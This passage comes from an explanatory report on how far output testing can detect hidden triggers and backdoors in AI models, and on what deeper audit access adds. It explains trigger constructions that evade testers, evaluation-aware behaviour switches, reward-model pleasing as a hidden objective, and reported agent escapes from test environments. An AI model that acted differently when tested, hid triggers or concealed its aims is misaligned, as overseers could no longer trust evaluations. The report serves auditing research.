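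In Srivastava's probabilistic model, some requests contain a trigger, a condition under which the system behaves differently. A randomly drawn test contains the trigger with probability at most ε, and a request in real use contains it with probability at least δ, where δ is larger than ε. L is the difference in average harm between requests with the trigger and requests without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

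Suppose the shop's assistant answers every question about gift cards wrongly and every other question correctly. In the tester's sample, one message in 10,000 mentions a gift card. Then the shop runs a Christmas promotion, and half of all customers ask about gift cards. If a wrong reply counts as 1 and a correct one as 0, then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1.

The tester wants to estimate the average harm in real use from m random tests. Srivastava compares two systems, a safe one with no trigger and an unsafe one that replies identically except when the trigger is present. The argument then runs as follows:

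1. A single test misses the trigger with probability at least 1 − ε, so all m tests miss it with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. When they all miss, the two systems give the same replies. If both systems were equally likely beforehand, the tester can only guess which one is behind the endpoint, and will be wrong half the time.
3. The two systems' average harm in use differs by at least δL. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two values is off by at least δL/2.
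4. Multiplying these gives an expected error of at least (1 − ε)ᵐ × ½ × δL/2, or

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is an average over the two systems, so at least one of them has an expected error that large, whatever estimation method the tester uses. In the gift card example with 1,000 tests, (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.905, so the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11.

Srivastava's bound is correct, but a tighter argument doubles it to about 0.23. When all the tests miss, the tester's estimate is the same for both systems, so its distances from the two true values must add up to at least δL. The average error is then at least δL/2.

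After 1,000 clean tests, the usual upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, but that limit doesn't apply during the promotion, when the assistant fails on half of all messages. It would take about 30,000 messages from the old sample for a 95% chance of including one that involves a gift card, while five messages from the week of the promotion would give a 97% chance.

### Choosing queries adaptively

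A good tester follows up on odd replies as well as sampling at random. An odd reply about store credit, for example, might lead to a question about vouchers and then to one about gift cards. But in the worst case, there are no odd replies to follow up on.

Srivastava constructs such a case by assigning every possible request a random number between 0 and 1 and making each request whose number is below ε a trigger. Until the tester sends a trigger, every reply is the same as the safe system's, so the replies don't help the tester choose the next request. Each new request therefore has a chance ε of being a trigger. With ε = 0.0001, 1,000 requests have at most a 10% chance of including one.

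The bound for adaptive testers is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which has ε where the passive bound has δ and is only about 0.00002 for these numbers. Scattering the trigger at random makes it as rare for customers, on average, as for testers, so the harm that goes unnoticed is small. Srivastava's theorem shows that clever questions may be no better than random ones at finding a trigger, but not that a large danger can escape an adaptive tester.

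### Triggers that need a secret

Srivastava assumes that the software around the model holds a secret, so that a trigger can be common in use and still be out of an adaptive tester's reach. The construction uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, the trapdoor.

Every request comes with a code, and the system misbehaves if applying the function to the code gives the request. In tests, the code is unrelated to the request, so if each is 128 bits long, the system misbehaves about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tests. In real use, the deployment software uses the trapdoor to reverse the function and attaches the resulting code to every request, so the trigger is always present and δ = 1. Under the usual assumptions of cryptography, no tester with a realistic amount of computing power can tell this system from a safe one.

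The proof requires that the tester can't compute the function even in its easy direction. Otherwise, the tester could pick any code, compute the request that matches it, and send the two together. Srivastava states this condition plainly, but it makes the result much less interesting. If the function has to stay secret anyway, a random 128-bit password would do almost the same job without any unproven assumption. A billion guesses would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ of finding the password.

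Either device hides the bad behaviour only if the tester cannot use the system the way customers do. If the shop's website attaches the code to every message, a tester who writes through the website sends the code too, and sees the bad behaviour at once. The result applies to a tester who calls the model directly, or whom the website recognises and treats differently.

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and some parts are more reliable than others. Anyone can check the passive bound by hand. Proposition 9.1, which extends the bounds to triggers that change replies only partly, appears inconsistent with its own assumptions, which makes it unsafe to rely on. It assumes that the two systems' replies to a trigger differ by at least an amount c, but the proof works only if they differ by at most c. When c is 1, the adaptive bound in the proof comes out as zero, although Srivastava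 claims it matches the earlier theorem. The proof of another theorem, about white-box probes, still contains a calculation that fails partway and starts again.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved a stronger result in 2022, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor is a trigger planted on purpose. In their setting, a client such as a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, perhaps to approve loans. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone with the key can make small changes to a loan application so that it contains a valid signature, and the classifier then gives whatever answer the company chose. An efficient tester who lacks the key and can only query the classifier will not find even one input on which its answer differs from that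 of a classifier without the backdoor. This holds even if the tester knows how to verify signatures, so the proof doesn't need Srivastava's condition.

A person who could read that classifier's weights might notice the signature check. But for two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues planted backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect, even with the full weights. The first kind uses random Fourier features, a standard technique, and its backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who also has the training data. The second is a small network with random weights. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and they don't cover language models, but they show that white-box access doesn't guarantee detection.

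### Normative indistinguishability

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies similar reasoning to a system's aims. An "alignment hypothesis" here is a complete account of how a system would act in every possible conversation, whether because of its goals, its preferences or rules that it follows. Santos-Grueiro speaks of normative indistinguishability when two different hypotheses predict exactly the same distribution of everything an evaluator can observe. The argument has three premises:

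1. The evaluator observes the system in only a finite set of conversations.
2. The system's behaviour may depend on signals that correlate with testing, such as the format of a prompt.
3. At least two hypotheses agree on every tested conversation and disagree on some others.

It follows that no test confined to those conversations can establish which of the two hypotheses is true.

The logic is sound, but the third premise contains almost the whole conclusion. If two hypotheses agree on everything the evaluator tests, the tests can't separate them. The proof would work without the premise about signals, which only helps to explain how such a pair might arise. The first premise is true of any test suite. Whether the theorem applies in practice therefore depends on whether such pairs exist for real systems, which is an empirical question. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem conditional and doesn't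 claim that well-behaved systems are deceptive.

In a small simulation, two agents cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. The bridge always has blue guardrails in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent is always careful, while the other takes a risky short cut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In use, they failed 0.024% and 48.4% of the time, respectively. Santos-Grueiro designed both agents, so the simulation shows how the problem can arise but doesn't measure how common it is.

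He also trained a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print a label meaning "refuse" when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when it indicated deployment. With the exact system prompts from training, the model printed the right label every time, even for user messages that were not in its training data.

The switch rarely worked when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts. The model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) and no valid label in two-thirds of cases. Only one of the 1,440 reworded deployment prompts produced "comply". He takes this as further evidence that test results are a poor guide to behaviour in nearby situations. A tester who tried a few paraphrases would also have seen at once that something was wrong, unlike someone who tried a few combinations on a lock.

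### How much the worst case matters

Critics can reasonably object that nobody trains an assistant to behave like a combination lock. Srivastava concedes that the bounds describe worst-case systems and don't imply that typical models have hidden triggers. Models also tend to generalize, so an assistant that handles returns correctly in English and Spanish will probably do so in Portuguese. Failures often leave traces in similar requests, which may also fail occasionally or come close to failing. Fluri and colleagues' targeted search for contradictions and Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures both relied on such traces.

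A related objection is that training favours simple solutions, and a hidden switch is an unnecessary complication. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples was enough to create one. But that fine-tuning trained the switch directly, so it shows that a model can easily learn one, not that it would do so while learning something else.

Commercial systems provide better evidence. Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have had a 74% chance of never triggering it, while a researcher who builds frontier language models might have triggered it repeatedly. Srivastava's ε and δ describe this gap between ordinary traffic and one group of users, although Anthropic added the safeguard deliberately.

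"Calculator hacking" was far more common in real use of an OpenAI model than replayed conversations had predicted, though nobody intended it. In experiments on evaluation awareness, some models could also tell standard tests from real use almost perfectly when asked, so they have the information needed to switch behavior between the two.

These cases show that behaviour in commercial systems can depend on context in ways that tests miss, but not that such behaviour is usually impossible to find, which the theorems assume. How worried a tester should be therefore depends largely on how likely a hidden trigger was before testing, because clean tests lower that probability only slowly. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant has a trigger that appears in one test in 10,000. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance is still about 0.9%. It takes 30,000 clean tests to bring it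 down to about 0.05%.

Statisticians have found a similar limit in testing whether learning algorithms are stable. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, call an algorithm stable if removing one example from its training data rarely changes its predictions by much. This is unrelated to whether an endpoint's answers agree or stay the same over time. In their setting, the tester can run the algorithm but can't read its code, and wants a test that is valid for every possible algorithm and data source.

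Suppose "rarely" means at most 10% of the time, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of certifying an unstable algorithm. If the tester can do at most ten full training runs, the probability of certifying even a perfectly stable algorithm is at most 0.05 × (1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 14%. Luo and Barber conclude that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method valid in all cases. Their theorem doesn't apply to endpoints, but an endpoint test meant to work for every possible system is limited in much the same way.

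### Restrictions that would restore a guarantee

Testing can give a guarantee for a restricted class of systems. Santos-Grueiro mentions systems without memory and systems that follow a linear rule. Suppose the shop takes refund decisions away from the language model and gives them to ordinary code that looks at 12 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the customer has opened the box. A harness can try all 4,096 possible combinations in minutes. If the code has no memory and uses no other information, passing every test proves that it decides correctly. If instead the refund is a fixed amount plus fixed multiples of the price, the shipping cost and the number of days since purchase, four well-chosen tests determine the formula.

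It also helps to assume a minimum size for any trigger. If every possible trigger covers at least 1% of the test distribution, and a single triggered reply is enough to reveal it, about 300 clean tests rule out a trigger with 95% confidence. The minimum is hard to justify, though. There might be a reason to assume it for an assistant that handles all payment methods through the same few steps, but there generally isn't for a language model that reads free text.

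Guarantees also become possible if the system has little information about whether it is in a test. Let I be the mutual information between everything the system observes and whether the request is a test or real use, with the two equally likely. It is zero if the system's observations give no clue, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they always settle the matter. Santos-Grueiro shows that the total variation distance between the system's behaviour in tests and in use is at most

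√(2I).

The failure rates in testing and real use can't differ by more than this distance. To guarantee that they stay within 10 percentage points of each other, I must be no more than 0.005, less than 1% of the value needed for perfect recognition. Differences in the content of requests also count toward I, so the bound is useful only when tests look almost exactly like real traffic. If the tester draws test requests at random from that traffic and runs them under the same conditions, I is zero and the failure rates are equal.

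The shop can also limit the harm, which is the L in Srivastava's formula. If ordinary code blocks every refund above €20 until an employee approves it, the assistant may still have a trigger that no test will find, but the trigger can't cost the shop much per request. Lowering L from 1 to 0.01 reduces the passive bound for the gift-card example from 0.11 to 0.0011.

Replies alone can't prove that any of these restrictions holds. A provider might claim that refunds depend on only 12 yes-or-no facts, and the system might answer correctly for all 4,096 combinations. It could still be using a thirteenth fact, such as whether the customer paid with a gift card, if none of the test messages mentioned one. To rule that out, the tester has to see the code or trust someone who has.

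## Finding the cause of an inconsistency and what deeper access adds

On Monday, a customer asks the shop's AI assistant how to replace the battery in her headphones. It refuses, saying that opening a lithium battery pack is dangerous. On Tuesday, she sends the same message and gets step-by-step instructions. The shop wants to know why the answer changed, because it can undo its own edits to the assistant but not an update by the AI company.

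Several causes fit:

- The assistant may refuse this request some of the time, and she happened to get one reply of each kind.
- The AI company may have replaced the model's weights overnight.
- The company or the shop may have edited a system prompt or relaxed a filter.
- A router may have sent the two requests to different models.
- The assistant may remember that on Monday evening she mentioned repairing electronics for a living.
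- The shop may have added a repair guide to the documents that the assistant searches.

### Ruling out causes from outside

Chance is the first explanation to check, because it doesn't require the assistant to have changed. Suppose the tester sends the request 100 times on Tuesday, each time in a new conversation, and gets 20 refusals. At that rate, an unchanged assistant would refuse on Monday and answer on Tuesday 16% of the time, so chance is enough to explain the two replies. If all 100 requests are answered, Tuesday's refusal rate is probably below 3%, and chance looks less likely.

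How the tester found the case also matters. If an assistant refuses each of 1,000 different requests 2% of the time, there will be about 20 that it refuses on Monday and answers on Tuesday. A tester who searches the logs for inconsistent responses will find those 20 even though the assistant hasn't changed.

For the other causes, the tester varies one thing at a time and repeats the request on each side of the comparison.

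| Comparison | A difference points to | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's account and a new one | Memory | Memory from routing by account |
| These headphones and a similar pair the shop doesn't sell | Retrieved content | A repair guide from a prompt that names the shop's products |
| Many accounts over several hours | Routing, if replies cluster by account or time | A router from a gradual rollout of new weights |
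| The shop's website and the AI company's API, each against earlier replies | A change by the shop, if only the website's replies differ | The shop's edit from a company change that reaches only some customers |
| Unrelated prompts on which two tokens used to tie | New weights, a new system prompt or new hardware, if the ties broke | These three from one another |

The last comparison needs an endpoint that accepts a temperature near zero. If the ties still hold, a relaxed filter becomes a more likely cause than new weights, because a filter doesn't alter the model's token probabilities on unrelated prompts.

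Monday's reply may contain a clue to the cause if the harness saved all of it. On Anthropic's API, for example, the stop reason shows when a classifier declined the request, but a customer on the shop's website sees only the text.

Without stored replies, the tester can examine only the system as it runs on Tuesday. Even if the customer's account and a new one get the same replies that day, memory could still have affected the replies on Monday, when a stricter prompt was in place.

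Suppose the comparisons rule out chance, memory, retrieved content and routing, and no ties remain. The company may have trained the model on examples of good repair advice, or added a sentence to its hidden prompt telling the model to give such advice. Either could produce the same replies to every probe. Asking the assistant for its reasons doesn't help much either. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations of their answers tend not to match how they reached those answers.

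### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that difficulties like these make black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers choose inputs by rules of thumb. They can miss failures that ordinary test sets don't elicit, such as those caused by backdoors or jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training). Testers also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.

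The results of outside testing depend on the queries the testers choose. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the flaw. Explanations are unreliable too, because changing part of an input and watching the output often fails to identify what caused a decision.

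The paper reviews other people's experiments, and its points vary in strength. A tester who has the weights faces just as many possible inputs but can search them better using gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output. In image recognition, this finds failures far more effectively than unguided search. Language models are harder to search this way because text consists of separate tokens and can't be changed by small amounts. Outside testers can also use gradients on an open model, then try the resulting attacks on a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed with white-box access to open models.

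Companies have an interest in arguing that auditors don't need deeper access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur make a more careful case for testing outputs, which are direct evidence about the system customers use. Filters might always block a dangerous tendency found in the weights, and the shop's prompt might make a harmless model give bad advice. But they concede that black-box audits can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed best practices, and may not provide what a court needs. They suggest adding information where necessary, such as token probabilities, but think full access to everything involved in building the system is often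 unnecessary.

So neither side claims that black-box access is always enough. They differ mainly over how much more access to ask for, and the right amount depends on what the audit has to establish. Replies are enough to prove that the assistant gave a customer dangerous instructions, but they seldom show why it did so.

### What each level of access adds

Token probabilities would have helped most in judging whether the difference was due to chance. Suppose the shop had recorded a combined probability of 0.60 for typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", on Monday and 0.02 on Tuesday. Two requests would then have shown a change that otherwise takes many repeats on both days to detect. But the shop could not have told from these figures whether the company had changed the weights or the prompt.

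Logs and version records can reveal much more about the cause. A complete log shows everything that went into each reply, including the system prompt, the remembered facts, the retrieved documents, the model version and the filter's decision. The shop could compare Monday's entry with Tuesday's to see whether the assistant had retrieved a repair guide or a router had chosen another model. The shop holds some of these records itself, but it has to trust the AI company for the rest, and those may be incomplete or wrong.

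Records also show only what changed, and several things may have changed on the same night. To find out which change mattered, someone has to run the old and new parts in every combination. The results might look like this:

| Refusals in 100 runs | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 60 | 57 |
| **New weights** | 55 | 2 |

Neither change made much difference alone, but together they nearly eliminated the refusals. Reversing either one would bring most of them back. The question of whether the weights or the prompt caused the change therefore has no good answer, even for someone with full access. The experiment also requires the company to have kept the old weights. The number of combinations to test doubles with each part that changed, so ten changes would give 1,024.

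A tester with separate access to the filter can send it the battery question directly, then send the same question to the model with the filter off. This shows which of them refuses. The whole product still needs testing, because customers use the two together.

Fine-tuning access is more useful for finding hidden abilities than for explaining a refusal. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If a few examples are enough to turn refusals into competent instructions, the model probably already had the knowledge, but if it takes thousands, the training may have taught it. A model may still have an ability that fine-tuning fails to bring out, since a better choice of examples might have worked. Even a successful attempt doesn't show that the model would use the ability without the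 extra training.

A tester with access to activations can look for information that the model has but doesn't express. The usual tool is a small classifier that takes activations as input, which this report calls an internal probe. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can show only that the collected replies contain no pandering. If a classifier can't tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander, because it may lack the information it would need to do so. It still isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

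An internal probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, which a tester can check by intervening on the activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes concept erasure, which removes a feature from the model's internal representation to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If erasing "danger" stopped the model from refusing the battery question, that would be good evidence that the feature contributes to the refusal, but it wouldn't show why the feature had less effect on Tuesday than on Monday.

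Access to the weights allows all of these methods, but they may not find everything, since some backdoors are provably undetectable even with the weights.

### Whether looking inside finds more

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the value of deeper access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, pleasing the programs that score replies during training, and asked four teams to investigate the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the aim. The fourth team could only send requests and did not find it.

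The result is weak evidence that deeper access helps. If access had made no difference, that team would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the contest doesn't show how much access to the weights contributed. All the teams also knew there was something to look for.

In a second result, from a medical setting, Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards from a model's internal representations and the model's output performance. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), who cite this work in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, take it to mean that understanding a model doesn't give control over it.

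The activations contained information about hazards that the replies often failed to reflect, so examining the model's internals revealed something that output tests would miss. But an auditor who relied on the activations alone would have rated the system much too highly, because patients receive the replies.

Konrad and colleagues use the result in a broader argument against making internal transparency the decisive condition for deploying AI. They argue that transparency is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors the system or has the authority to withdraw it. Hospitals require evidence that a surgeon is competent in a defined role, monitor her results, and can stop her from practising, but they don't need a theory of her thought processes before letting her operate.

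*The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes judging each deployment on six points: a defined area of use, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. Failing any one would block approval. AI medical devices in the US do badly on monitoring. The paper cites a review of 692 approved devices, of which only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

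*The Open-Box Fallacy* is a position paper from May 2026 that Konrad's website listed as under review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its comparison with surgeons works best for failures that show up in results. The comparison is weaker for a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Konrad and colleagues largely concede. They accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and object only to requiring it everywhere.

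In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governance frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a system has no hidden objectives, but that tests of its outputs can't verify this. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access such claims require and the access auditors can get. Their criticism of output tests is sound, but more access would not close the gap unless internal methods could prove that no hidden objective exists, and so far they can't.

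To train an internal probe, a tester needs labelled examples of what it should detect. A probe trained on a model's obvious lies may miss subtler ones, and nobody can collect examples of a hidden aim that nobody has thought of.

### Who can get deeper access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the provider's compliance if the information it has requested isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations and request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

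The detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go further than the article's wording suggests. They allow the European Commission to ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and permission to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. This access can be as extensive as that of the provider's own employees.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for the provider to recognise individual probes and treat them differently. The provider would still know that an evaluation was under way, because it has to grant the access, and the model might recognise a test from its content. Ordinary customer accounts would therefore remain useful as a check. Article 92 concerns the general-purpose model, so it doesn't by itself give access to the shop's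 system prompt or document store.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an evaluation under Article 92 as a possible next step if the answers are insufficient. On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Access to a company's logs can't make up for events that the company failed to notice or record.

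Later that month, several civil-society groups urged EU leaders to support the full range of enforcement measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They complained that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt whether the EU AI Act covers incidents during pre-release testing, though a Commission official argued that it could if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

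Voluntary access has moved faster. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access".

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR could therefore investigate a change in a model's behaviour but couldn't look up a customer's conversation. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require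 narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

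OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. These are private agreements, and the companies still choose who examines them.

### Secure access and its costs

Companies worry that outsiders with deep access could leak or steal their models. Tlaie and Farrell list threats ranging from an evaluator accidentally posting an access key online to government espionage. A leak could also harm the public, since whoever obtained the weights could remove the model's safety training.

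A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their own analyses there, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. An auditor might train a probe on the model's internals or fine-tune a copy of the model without downloading it. Besides the weights, the interface has to restrict results that someone could use to reconstruct them, such as the products of weights and activations. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

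Auditors can also work at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the most secure format, but in March 2025 they judged it unfeasible as a general requirement without an international authority, because governments might fear espionage. In the meantime, they recommended voluntary visits, such as METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

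Technical protection for remote evaluations was less mature. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so an evaluator could test a model without seeing the weights. Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models. They had more hope for trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read, but wrote that it was unknown whether these could handle models with billions of parameters.

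Contracts can add confidentiality training, penalties for leaks and rules on conflicts of interest. These protections can also limit what the public learns. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets.

The most thorough audits would also take years. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a "high assurance" level with white-box access, several accredited auditors and years of continuous monitoring. Even this could miss extremely sophisticated deception, for instance if someone had compromised the monitoring system or several parties had colluded.

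With secure access, an auditor may examine a different model from the one customers use. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. A matching hash shows that the auditor received the files the company claimed to submit, but not that the public endpoint runs them.

To check that, the auditor can use the verified copy as a trusted reference, which outside testers of closed models usually lack. The auditor can run the copy with the same prompt, settings and filters as the public endpoint, then compare the two sets of outputs with Model Equality Testing. The auditor can send the endpoint's requests from ordinary customer accounts and repeat the test after updates.
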